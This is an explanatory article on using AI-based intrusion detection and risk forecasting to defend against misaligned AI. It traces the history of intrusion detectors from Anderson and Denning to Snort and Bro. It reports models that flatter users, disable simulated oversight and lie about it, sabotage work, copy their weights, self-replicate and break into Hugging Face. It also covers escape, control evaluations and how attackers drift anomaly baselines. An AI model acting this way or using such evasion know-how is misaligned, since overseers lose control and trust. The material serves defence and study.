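# Using AI to Defend Against Misaligned AI: Intrusion Detection and Risk Prediction

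## What does it mean to use AI to defend against misaligned AI?

Using AI to defend against misaligned AI means using AI systems that serve human aims to detect and forecast harm from AI systems that do not. Some AI safety researchers propose building this defence from existing software that detects break-ins to computer systems and existing machine learning methods that forecast risks, often from text.

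*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the right goals. They then add security measures, such as monitoring and access limits, which can reduce the damage if the training fails. Defensive AI mostly belongs to this second line, and it can also protect organisations that had no part in building the model that threatens them.

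### The basic terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Flattery is a common example. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, a user asked an AI assistant to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it. The assistant's verdict matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. An aligned assistant would judge the argument on its merits and say if it was weak, even if the user liked it.

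A model can acquire an unwanted aim without anyone programming it in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but the answers were no more correct than before. Second, the model may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

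Definitions of misalignment differ on whether a system must know that it is causing harm. Shah and colleagues call harm misalignment only if the system causes it "knowingly", where knowledge includes anything that could in principle be found in the model or its training. By their definition, an AI that burns out a power line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance has made a mistake and is not misaligned. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no such condition. A defender monitoring the grid will often be unable to distinguish a mistake from misalignment until well after the event.

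An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or filling in web forms, over many steps. While a chatbot can suggest a holiday itinerary, an agent can also search for flights, compare prices and book the seats. The same ability to operate computers can also let an agent break into them.

The usual reference for the term *intrusion* is the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gives two definitions. Under one, an intruder gains or tries to gain access to a system without authorisation, as when a stranger guesses the password to someone's email. The other covers any set of actions that attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a resource. It also includes a hospital clerk who is authorised to open patient records and uses that access to read a neighbour's. This wider definition is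 more useful here because many AI systems that could do harm already have valid access.

An intrusion detection system is software that looks for suspicious activity and alerts administrators (NIST, *intrusion detection system (IDS)*). Most people have seen a simple example in the message that someone has signed in to their account from an unfamiliar device. These systems analyze telemetry, the logs and measurements that computers and networks produce about their own activity. Some products also stop the suspicious activity they find, and NIST (2007) treats the two functions together as "intrusion detection and prevention systems".

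Risk prediction means estimating how likely a harmful event is, or how large it would be, before it happens. A car insurer does this when it sets the premium for a new driver. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use driving to show how risk can be divided into a hazard, the exposure to it, and the vulnerability of whatever it strikes. Driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces the exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces the vulnerability. They write risk as the product of these factors but add that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, so the formula shouldn't be expected to produce a number. Dividing risk this way helps show which factors can still be reduced after a warning. A company that expects an attack usually has no power over the attacker, but it can reduce its exposure by disconnecting a server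 or its vulnerability by repairing a flaw.

### Where the misaligned AI stands

A misaligned AI may attack an organisation from outside, work inside it with the organisation's permission, or run beyond the control of any operator. Its position largely determines what evidence the defender has.

When an AI attacks from outside, it runs on someone else's computers, and the defender sees only what it does on the defender's own systems, such as login attempts, network connections, commands, and files opened or copied. The defender can't see the AI's instructions or reasoning. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, correlated signals in its security telemetry to find a break-in by AI agents. Such records can show that an attack is under way, but they are much weaker evidence of who or what is behind it.

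The insider is an AI system that the organisation runs itself. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat AI models in sensitive roles much as they treat staff with security clearances. They define insider risk as authorised access combined with damaging actions, intentional or not. AI models now have authorised access to classified US military networks, among other places. As evidence of damaging actions, the memo cites experiments in which models sabotaged work, secretly used forbidden tools, or tried to copy their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such behaviour in a contrived test does not show how a model will behave in real use.

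They call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose. This is true of the harm but less true of the evidence, because an employer can record far more about an AI agent than about a person. OpenAI, for example, monitors the coding agents it uses internally. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor normally receives the whole conversation, including the messages, the tool calls and their outputs, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes down as it works. No security office has had an equivalent record of a human spy. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems will probably do more specialised tasks than human employees, so an organisation can restrict their permissions more precisely.

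An insider already has access, so the defender can't rely on catching a break-in. When a valid account opens a file it is allowed to open, this looks like ordinary work, and any sign of trouble lies in the purpose or the pattern of activity. Evidence from the model itself can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then made false statements about what they had done.

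An escaped system keeps running where its operator can no longer stop it, for instance because it has copied its weights to computers the operator does not control. Escape is different from leaving a sandbox. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. An agent that breaks out of one can reach systems it was not meant to access, but if the model still runs on the operator's machines, the operator can switch it off and read its records. The operator can do neither once the weights run elsewhere.

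The former operator may then know only that a copy exists, and the organisations the copy attacks are in the same position as victims of any outside attacker. Other evidence has to come from the copy's surroundings. An escaped system would need computing power from somewhere, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "ecosystem monitoring" for tracking such things as computing power, hardware and the origin of models. The same report judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. That judgement is becoming outdated, since by June Pistillo and colleagues listed self-replication among the behaviours researchers had observed in experiments.

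These positions are relative to a particular defender, so one AI system can occupy two of them at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. They were outside attackers to Hugging Face but insiders to OpenAI. CBS News reported in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own internal networks in a separate incident.

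### Detection and prediction

Detection concerns what is happening now or has just happened, while prediction concerns what may happen. People can sensibly use them for different things.

Suppose a hospital uses a common brand of appointment software. On Monday, a forecasting system uses public reports of attacks on other hospitals with the same software to raise its estimate of an attack within the month from 2% to 15%. This hospital hasn't been attacked yet and probably won't be, so the staff take precautions that are worthwhile even if no attack comes. They install an overdue update, make a backup that is not connected to the network, and arrange for someone to be on call at night. At two on Thursday morning, the intrusion detection system raises an alert because an account that normally reads appointment lists is copying patient files. The staff suspend the account, cut the server off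 from the network, and go through the logs to find out what data was taken.

The hospital would have been foolish to cut off its server on Monday over a 15% chance of trouble sometime that month, or to respond to Thursday's alert by scheduling an update. Alerts are also easier to check than forecasts. An investigator can often tell within hours whether an alert was correct. But neither an attack nor its absence would prove a 15% forecast wrong, so only a long series of forecasts can show whether events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time.

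In practice, intrusion detection and risk prediction inform each other, because a small intrusion detected today is evidence about a larger one tomorrow. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that researchers found signs that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site in May, two months before the July break-in. Detecting that activity in May would also have given defenders grounds to forecast the break-in.

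### How to measure a detector

A detector can err by missing something harmful or by flagging something harmless. Four measures describe how often each error happens and how often an alert is correct. Suppose a company's AI agents complete 1,000 work sessions, 20 of which are harmful, and a detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
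| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The true positive rate is the share of harmful sessions that the detector flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 18 of 67, or about 27%.

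People easily confuse the true positive rate with precision, which here would mean believing that 90% of alerts are correct when only 27% are. The detector does catch 90% of harmful sessions, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than there are harmful sessions. Precision would be even lower if harmful sessions were rarer.

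An operator can usually reduce false positives at the expense of more missed attacks, or the reverse, by changing how suspicious a session must look before the detector flags it. IEEE's *Network intrusion* describes this trade-off for prevention systems, which block traffic automatically. In these systems, a false positive interrupts legitimate service, but a threshold high enough to avoid such interruptions may let real attacks through.

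A working security team would not have the table's row totals. It learns the detector's precision by investigating the 67 alerts, but it does not learn about the two harmful sessions among the 933 that raised no alert, so it cannot work out the true positive rate from daily operations alone. To estimate that rate, someone has to stage attacks and count how many the detector catches. Shah and colleagues describe a version of this for misaligned AI, called a control evaluation, in which testers prompt or retrain a model to attempt harm and then observe how far it gets past the safeguards.

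### Misuse and misalignment

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of its developer. Their example is a hacker who gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself has the harmful aim, and users may not have asked for anything harmful. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

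Someone trying to stop an attack may not be able to tell whether a person directed the AI agent or it acted on its own. A stolen password works the same way whether a criminal told the agent to use it or the agent decided to while pursuing another task. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it had not determined which language model powered the agents, according to *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* in eSecurity Planet. It became public only later that no human had ordered the attack. OpenAI attributed the attack to misaligned behaviour, according to *AI agents are going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

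The same detector may face both malicious people and misaligned AI. Software that flags unusual copying of files can do so whether a person or an AI initiated it. Hendrycks and Mazeika list both misuse and unexpected model behaviour among the things that anomaly detection, the flagging of departures from normal activity, can help to find. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) quotes OpenAI's position that safeguards must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models.

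Once the immediate danger has passed, the distinction between misuse and misalignment matters again. If a person misused the model, the operator can close that person's account and perhaps call the police. If the model is misaligned, closing one account achieves little because every other copy may have the same flaw, so the operator has to restrict or retrain the model. The operator is also best placed to tell which happened, since it can look up what the user asked for.

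## Who has proposed this, and how would the defence work?

Writers on the future of AI were discussing a guardian AI by 2011, years before language models could operate a computer. The early version was a single machine with enormous powers. Most later proposals are more modest, such as giving many organisations better intrusion detectors and forecasting tools, although the idea of a powerful good AI that stops a bad one has persisted.

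### The AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. Humanity would use the time before then to learn how to create much more powerful AI safely. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold back runaway growth in machine intelligence forever.

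Goertzel argued that nobody can realistically halt technology, that it lets small groups do ever more damage with fewer resources, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch over it. If this is true, an automated watcher looks attractive. But the argument also depends on the nanny being much easier to build than an AI that keeps good goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself. Goertzel tried to make it easier by giving the nanny strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. Finally, it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its goals, though Goertzel admitted that it might misread this instruction too.

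According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that reliably acts in humanity's interest. They are very likely right about a machine this powerful. If its goals were even slightly wrong, it would pursue them using the world's surveillance systems and a robot workforce, and by design nobody else would be strong enough to correct it.

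### Cyberdefence as safety research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more practical version. It divided ML safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which means using machine learning to make the surroundings of AI systems less hazardous. Its examples of systemic safety were cybersecurity and institutional decision-making. Even a well-behaved model runs alongside ordinary software, and someone who breaks into that software may be able to take control of the model. Leaders can also make a reliable technology dangerous by misjudging a crisis. The paper points to nuclear weapons, which were reliable throughout the Cold War but still came close to causing a catastrophe several times.

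For cybersecurity, the paper suggests using machine learning to detect intruders and impersonators, find flaws in code, recognise malicious programs that hide their purpose, and flag programs that send network traffic they shouldn't. Machine learning could also predict the next phases of an attack that has already begun. Researchers could judge these warnings by how early they come, how many are correct, how many attacks they catch and how well they are explained. In 2021, the idea that models might also repair security flaws was still speculative.

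The paper proposes giving decision-makers forecasting systems that combine more information than a human forecaster can. Researchers could test these systems on pivotal events in history, giving them only data from before each event. The paper warns that leaders might rely too heavily on such a system, or take bigger risks because they had it.

The attackers in the cybersecurity part of this agenda are mostly people. Misaligned AI comes up elsewhere in the paper, in a passage suggesting that anomaly detectors could watch an AI agent for unexpected activity and help determine when to stop it. Hendrycks and Mazeika connected cyberdefence more directly to catastrophic risk a year later, and they gave three reasons for working on it:

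- Powerful AI may sit on private computers. If these are poorly secured, dangerous systems could get out and spread widely.
- Hackers could take over an AI system and direct it to cause harm.
- Automated cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure could push great powers towards conflict, which would give them a reason to develop AI weapons.

None of these reasons involves detecting a misaligned AI while it is misbehaving, which Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss under other headings. They write that if misaligned AIs ever served as weapons, anomaly detection might be essential for finding them, since they would probably be concealed. Under "cooperative AI", they imagine well-behaved AI systems working together to restrain misaligned ones. In their rough ratings of twelve research problems, cyberdefence is the only one with the top mark for tractability, and cooperative AI is among those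 with the lowest.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also want cyberdefence research to stay clearly defensive. They favour building threat detectors but not automated penetration testers (programs that attack a system to find its weak points), because an attacker could easily repurpose the testers. This follows from the paper's more general rule that safety research should avoid improving AI's general capabilities. For the same reason, they are tentative about forecasting tools for political leaders, and would favour them less if the work inevitably made models more capable in general. They think even detectors could be misused, since a totalitarian regime could use AI-powered anomaly detection to entrench itself.

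### Versions since 2023

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simple version of the idea in January 2024. He told TIME that if an AI behaved badly, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies. He meant both AI that someone had deliberately made bad and AI that was bad through poor design, so the idea covers misuse and misalignment. He was defending the open release of AI models, which he thought would speed up progress enough to keep the "bad guys" always behind.

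The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were open source. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. His argument depends on the good AIs being smarter than the bad ones, and this reply doesn't explain what would keep them smarter. LeCun also considered it "preposterous" that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He was giving a reason not to worry, whereas most of the other people in this section want someone to start building defences.

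Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, wanted defences that would work whichever AI turned out to be smarter. In late 2023 he published the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The essay introduced "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, in ways that do not concentrate power. Buterin applied it to physical security, biology, computer networks and information. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) said the technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He also preferred AI tools to highly autonomous agents. His defence relies less on policing than LeCun's and more on making targets harder to attack.

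Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology, does not rely on it alone in the worst case. The criticism he found most compelling was that there may not be time. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the world can't wait for new vaccines and secure software to spread, and must also slow the dangerous technology down. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he wanted the world to be able to cut available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an authorisation each week.

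In March 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a narrower proposal in *AI for AI safety*, to use AI labour for safety work. AI systems are likely to speed up the development of more capable AI. He argues that unless they speed up safety work comparably, people will probably lose control of AI, at least if alignment is hard and nobody slows development down. Much of this safety work is alignment research, but he also lists tasks that would make the world harder for a rogue AI to exploit: improving cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue AI activity, blocking attempts to manipulate people, and helping prepare for threats such as biological weapons. AI systems could also forecast risks, so that developers better understand what may happen if they go ahead.

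Carlsmith contrasts this with a "pivotal act", a single dramatic action by a powerful AI that saves the world. He thinks a very large number of smaller actions, by many people and AI systems, could improve the situation just as much. This is very different from the nanny proposal, in which everything depends on one machine.

The approach that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 starts with the developer treating its own model much like an untrusted insider. The developer can then monitor the model and limit its access without first determining whether it is misaligned.

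Ali Nouri (2025) proposed a "digital immune system" for the United States in *To defend against malicious AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Nouri calls defensive AI a third pillar of policy, alongside restrictions on chip exports and the safeguards that developers build into their models. The defending models would detect anomalies in particular settings, such as a power grid or a laboratory that makes DNA to order, and contain the threats they found.

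The threat in the article is malicious people, not misaligned AI. A detector in a substation may work the same way whoever sent the malicious code, but the wider strategy changes when the attacker is not human. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that a rogue AI would be a new class of threat actor, which traditional defence planning overlooks because it focuses on human opponents. They add that such an AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. If they are right, a country can't count on the fear of retaliation to prevent an attack and has to rely more on making attacks fail.

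The most ambitious plans combine all this in three parts. Defences for particular domains, such as networks and biology, would block specific attacks, AI safety and policy work would test and monitor the AI systems themselves, and decision support would help people in charge judge what is happening. Some proponents expect that the defending AI will itself need to be powerful enough to take over, and they assume that it will reliably do what its operators intend.

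### Six steps from forecast to warning

Together, these proposals suggest a sequence in which AI helps to forecast attacks, harden systems, detect, investigate and contain intrusions, and warn others. A company that runs an electricity grid could use AI at every step. How well aligned each AI system must be depends mostly on how much harm it could do before someone checked its work.

**Forecast.** The company can't prepare equally for every threat, so it uses a forecasting model to help decide what to prepare for first. Like the hospital's system in the earlier example, the model uses reports of attacks elsewhere. It can also use newly published software flaws and test results for new AI models. Its forecasts only have to be accurate enough to improve the company's priorities, and the model doesn't need to be able to break into anything.

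Carlsmith points out that forecasting gives unusually concrete, numerical feedback, which helps both to train a model and to assess it. However, scores are much better for detecting habitual errors than for detecting a single well-chosen lie. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives one event a probability of 1% when its honest estimate is 90%. If the event happens, the squared error on that question is about 0.98 instead of 0.01, but the average over all 1,000 questions worsens by only about 0.001. The company can accept this risk for routine planning, but before a decision with very high stakes, it would want a second forecast from an unrelated system.

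**Harden.** Next, AI systems look for flaws in the grid's software and repair them. Nouri cites the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as a demonstration that AI can find and patch vulnerabilities automatically. This step requires considerable skill in programming and security. It also fits poorly with the preference for clearly defensive tools, because the flaws a system finds could also be used to break in.

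A misaligned model could conceal a flaw it finds in code or disguise a new one as a repair. The company can rely less on the model's honesty by asking for formal verification, a mathematical proof that code has a stated property. A simple program can check the proof, whichever AI wrote it. Carlsmith suggests that AI might radically improve the security of the world's computers if it could verify enough code this way. The proof covers only the stated properties, so the company still has to choose them well.

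**Detect.** A detector in each substation raises an alert when a controller runs unfamiliar code or the voltage is abnormal. It needs to be fast, cheap to run and raise few false alarms, but it doesn't need general intelligence. Nouri notes that banks already use anomaly detection to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. For large computer networks, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that even human-level detection would not be enough, and they expect AI to become considerably better at it than people.

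A narrow detector of this kind has no aims of its own, so the concerns are whether it works and whether attackers can tamper with it. Alignment becomes relevant if the company gives the job to a general-purpose language model, which might recognise another AI's misconduct and not report it.

**Investigate.** The alert shows only that a controller ran unfamiliar code at 3:10 a.m. An investigator then has to find out how the code got there, which account installed it and whether other substations have it too. An AI doing this has to read logs from many systems and follow up one explanation after another, perhaps for hours, so it has to be a much more general model than detection requires. It also needs access to a lot of confidential data.

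Engineers can compare the evidence in the AI investigator's report with the original logs, but they will find it much harder to notice what the report leaves out. A misaligned investigator could protect an attacker by closing the case too early, so the company needs an investigator that is honest as well as capable. The company can at least limit the damage by letting the model read copies of the logs but not change anything.

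**Contain.** To stop the attack, the company may have to suspend accounts, cancel passwords or disconnect machines. An AI attacker can act faster than people can agree on a response, so there is pressure to let the defending AI act by itself. Nouri envisages a system that responds "before humans even know something is wrong". The system must predict how its responses would affect the grid well enough to avoid doing more damage than the attack. For example, the danger of disconnecting a controller may depend on whether staff can operate the substation by hand.

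Containment requires a more aligned AI than the other five steps do, because an AI that can shut down a grid's controls can cause a blackout itself. One way to lower this requirement is to give the AI less authority. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* recommends research on agents that prefer easily reversible actions to irreversible ones. The grid company might let its AI isolate a machine for ten minutes and require a person to approve anything longer, but a fast attacker may reach other machines while the AI waits for approval. The company can also act only on its own network, and it usually has no legal right to shut down the attacker's computers.

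**Share warnings.** Finally, the company tells other grid operators what it found, including the flaw the attacker used and the addresses the commands came from. A language model of ordinary ability can draft the notice and remove confidential details. But a false warning could lead dozens of operators to block a harmless supplier, so operators need to be able to confirm who sent it and inspect the evidence.

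Companies may also hesitate to reveal that they were attacked. Buterin argues that in many settings people will share information only if they are confident that others will use it for a single purpose, and he recommends cryptographic methods that can ensure this. Once other operators receive the warning, they can include it in their forecasting models and start hardening the same kind of controller before anyone attacks it.

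### The modest claim and the strong claim

People who favour defensive AI may be making either of two claims. The modest claim is that narrow tools can reduce the harm that misaligned AI does. This is true if the tools stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed, without costing too much or raising too many false alarms. It doesn't require solving alignment first, and a company can test it by staging attacks on its own systems. The cybersecurity agenda of 2021 and Nouri's digital immune system depend on little more than this claim.

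The strong claim is that aligned AI can stop a misaligned AI that is trying to take control of society. LeCun asserted this outright, and the AI nanny is a version in which a guardian AI prevents the attempt from starting. The claim holds only if aligned AI is at least roughly as capable as the attacker, people deploy it in time and give it enough authority to act, and it covers every route by which an AI could take over.

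Success with the modest claim says little about the strong one, and some arithmetic shows why. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers some of the holes in the others. Suppose that a defence has four layers, that each layer misses 20% of attacks, and that they fail independently. The share of attacks that gets through is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%. A company facing ordinary criminals would be delighted with that. Now suppose that a misaligned AI can make 1,000 separate attempts to take over and needs only one to succeed. The chance that at least one does is

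1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The real figure could be lower, because defenders learn from failed attempts, or higher, because an attacker that gets past one layer may be able to get past the rest.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. The four layers above have about 2.8 nines. With two more, the chance of a takeover in 1,000 attempts would fall from 80% to about 1.6%. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that some level of reliability is good enough for most risks, but that no level is good enough for existential catastrophes, because humanity can't tolerate even one.

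Carlsmith's position lies between the two claims. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve defences radically but cannot overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better defences enlarge the sweet spot, because an AI must then be more capable to take over. On this view, defenders have to keep a takeover out of reach while people make progress on alignment, rather than defeat a superintelligence in open conflict. Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists. AI that can help this much may already be able to take over, or development may move so fast that the world passes through the sweet spot before anyone can use it. He therefore suggests that if people can slow AI development for only a limited time, the sweet spot may be a good place to do it.

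In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) are far more pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development everywhere, and eventually to use them. Buterin and Carlsmith also want the world to be able to slow AI down, so they disagree with Barnett and Scher largely about how much defensive technology can achieve before that becomes necessary.

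## How did automated intrusion detection develop, and what limits it?

Automated intrusion detection began around 1980, when computers were already producing more logs than security staff could read. Researchers soon found that software could pick out unusual activity. But nearly all computer activity is harmless, including most unusual activity, and this still limits intrusion detectors.

### Reading the logs

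Histories of the field usually begin with *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. for a customer that wanted better security monitoring. The customer's machines already recorded who ran which job, when, and on which files. These audit trails were kept mostly for accounting, and few of the people who received them were responsible for security. The report proposed a program that would go through the audit trails once a day and print a list of exceptions for a security officer.

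The report ranked three kinds of internal threat by how hard they would be to find this way. A masquerader uses someone else's account, which adds to the owner's own activity and so should show up as odd hours, unusually frequent sessions, or unfamiliar files. A legitimate user who abuses valid access is harder to find because there may be no extra activity. According to the report, statistics would probably never catch someone who printed Snoopy calendars or took two extra records. A clandestine user, who has taken control of the machine and can switch off the recording, is the hardest to find. The report suggested that each major component keep its own log, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them. A misaligned AI working inside an organisation starts out as a legitimate user and becomes a clandestine one if it disables its own monitoring.

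To show how a program might measure abnormality, the report took five users and counted their logins in each hour of two days, about 20 days apart. If *A* and *B* are the counts for the two days, a user's score is

Σ (*Aᵢ* − *Bᵢ*)², summed over the 24 hours.

The five users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. In the report, the program was expected to flag the users who scored 107 and 41, though both may simply have had irregular habits. The report also noted that if someone normally logs in at all hours, no login can be outside their normal hours. This would be true of an AI agent that works around the clock.

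The prototype also flagged any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average for similar sessions. The report said these sessions fell in the outer 5%, but for a normal distribution the figure is 1%. Even at that rate, a site with 10,000 sessions a day and no intruders would get about 100 false alarms a day.

### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning turned these ideas into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). According to SRI's *History*, Denning and Peter Neumann developed the model in 1984 and 1985 at SRI International, a research institute in California. The model assumes that someone who exploits a system will use it abnormally. It has six parts:

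- **Subjects** are the users and programs that act.
- **Objects** are the files, programs and devices they act on.
- **Audit records** list each action with its time, any error and the resources it used.
- **Profiles** describe how a subject normally behaves towards an object.
- **Anomaly records** describe departures from a profile.
- **Activity rules** set what happens next, such as updating a profile or notifying the security officer.

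Suppose a payroll clerk logged in three times on five of the last ten working days and five times on the other five. The system stores only the number of days (10), the sum of the daily counts (40) and the sum of their squares (170). The mean is 40/10 = 4, and the standard deviation is √(170/10 − 4²) = 1. If the limit is four standard deviations from the mean, the system accepts anything from zero to eight logins a day. If someone with the clerk's stolen password brings the day's count to nine, the system writes an anomaly record.

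The clerk could set off this alarm without any intruder. Denning used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to show that a value falls more than *d* standard deviations from the mean at most 1/*d*² of the time. For *d* = 4, that is up to one day in 16, but it would be about one day in 16,000 if the clerk's logins followed a bell curve. A designer who doesn't know the distribution can't tell in advance whether false alarms will be frequent or rare.

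Denning described four other kinds of test. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as ten failed passwords within a few minutes, which needs no history. A multivariate test combines several measures. For example, nine short sessions might be normal for the clerk even if nine long ones are not. A Markov test uses the order of events. If the clerk nearly always opens the payroll program after logging in, a session that begins by listing other people's files is improbable even if each command is common. Time series tests also use the intervals between events, so they can detect gradual changes, but they require more computation.

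People's habits change, so the system has to keep updating its profiles, and an intruder can exploit this. Suppose the thief keeps the daily total at exactly eight logins, which raises no alarm. After ten such days, the mean has risen to 6 and the standard deviation to about 2.1, so the upper limit is now above 14, which nearly doubles the number of logins the system accepts.

### IDES and NIDES

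SRI built a prototype of the model, the Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES), by 1985. It ran on its own workstation and monitored some users of another computer in real time. A separate SRI study of mainframe logs showed that users' behaviour differed enough to tell them apart, and suggested that statistics might cut the logs that someone had to read by a factor of 100. By 1988, IDES also contained an expert system, a set of hand-written rules about known weaknesses and methods of attack (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988).

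Its successor, NIDES, also used both statistics and rules. Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1995), in *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)*, explain that statistics can reveal attacks on unknown weaknesses, while rules find attacks on known weaknesses more efficiently. A component called the resolver combined the results.

SRI distributed 30 copies of the 1994 test release, and running the software took a lot of work. The lists of files that each user had touched could grow to several thousand entries, which slowed the statistics down. SRI therefore let administrators exclude temporary files, but this would also exclude an intruder's activity in those files from the statistics. SRI also adapted the system for the FBI's case-management computers, but the FBI never used it outside test environments. SRI's explanation, given in brackets, is that cleared insiders "tend to be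 trusted, even if not trustworthy."

In the Safeguard project, SRI did better by profiling programs rather than people. It tested whether NIDES could recognise one program disguised as another. Anderson and colleagues report that it detected 101 of 130 masquerades, or 78%, and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless cases. Programs are easier to profile than people because they tend to do the same things each time and a site needs fewer profiles. But if one run in 1,000 were a masquerade, the system would still raise about 17 false alarms for every correct one.

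### Snort and Bro

SRI's early systems monitored users on particular machines, so they were poorly suited to detecting attacks that arrive over a network. Two systems from the late 1990s were designed to analyze network traffic directly, and both are still in use.

Martin Roesch released Snort in 1998 as a small, free program that checks network packets against signatures written as rules. Each rule has a header, which gives the protocol, addresses and ports to match, and options, which describe what to look for inside the packet. An early rule raised an alert if a web request contained the path of "phf", a program that came with some web servers and had a well-known flaw. An administrator could write such a rule within minutes of hearing about an attack and share it with other Snort users.

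Vern Paxson's Bro, which the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had been running since 1996, separates recording network activity from judging it. An event engine turns packets into a record of events, such as attempted connections and logins, and scripts written for the site then apply its policy to them. One failed connection means very little, but a script can keep track of which machines an outside address has tried and raise an alert when the number gets suspiciously large. A script can also enforce a local rule, such as a ban on logging in to the accounts server from abroad. Bro's developers renamed it Zeek in 2018.

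### What each method catches

Snort is mainly a signature detector, and the statistical half of NIDES is an anomaly detector. The two methods miss different things.

| Activity | Signature detection | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack, unchanged | Catches it | Catches it if it is unusual for the target |
| Known attack, modified | May miss it | Catches it if it is unusual for the target |
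| New attack | Usually misses it | May catch it |
| Stolen password, used at odd hours | Usually misses it | Likely to catch it |
| Employee taking a few extra files | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Harmless new software | Usually stays silent | Often raises a false alarm |

A more general signature matches more variations of an attack, but as Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* points out, it also matches more harmless activity. Vendors can't keep the signatures in a commercial product secret, and more skilled attackers will vary their methods to avoid a match. Anomaly detection has no list of attacks to get around, but a patient attacker can change what it treats as normal, as the example of the payroll clerk shows.

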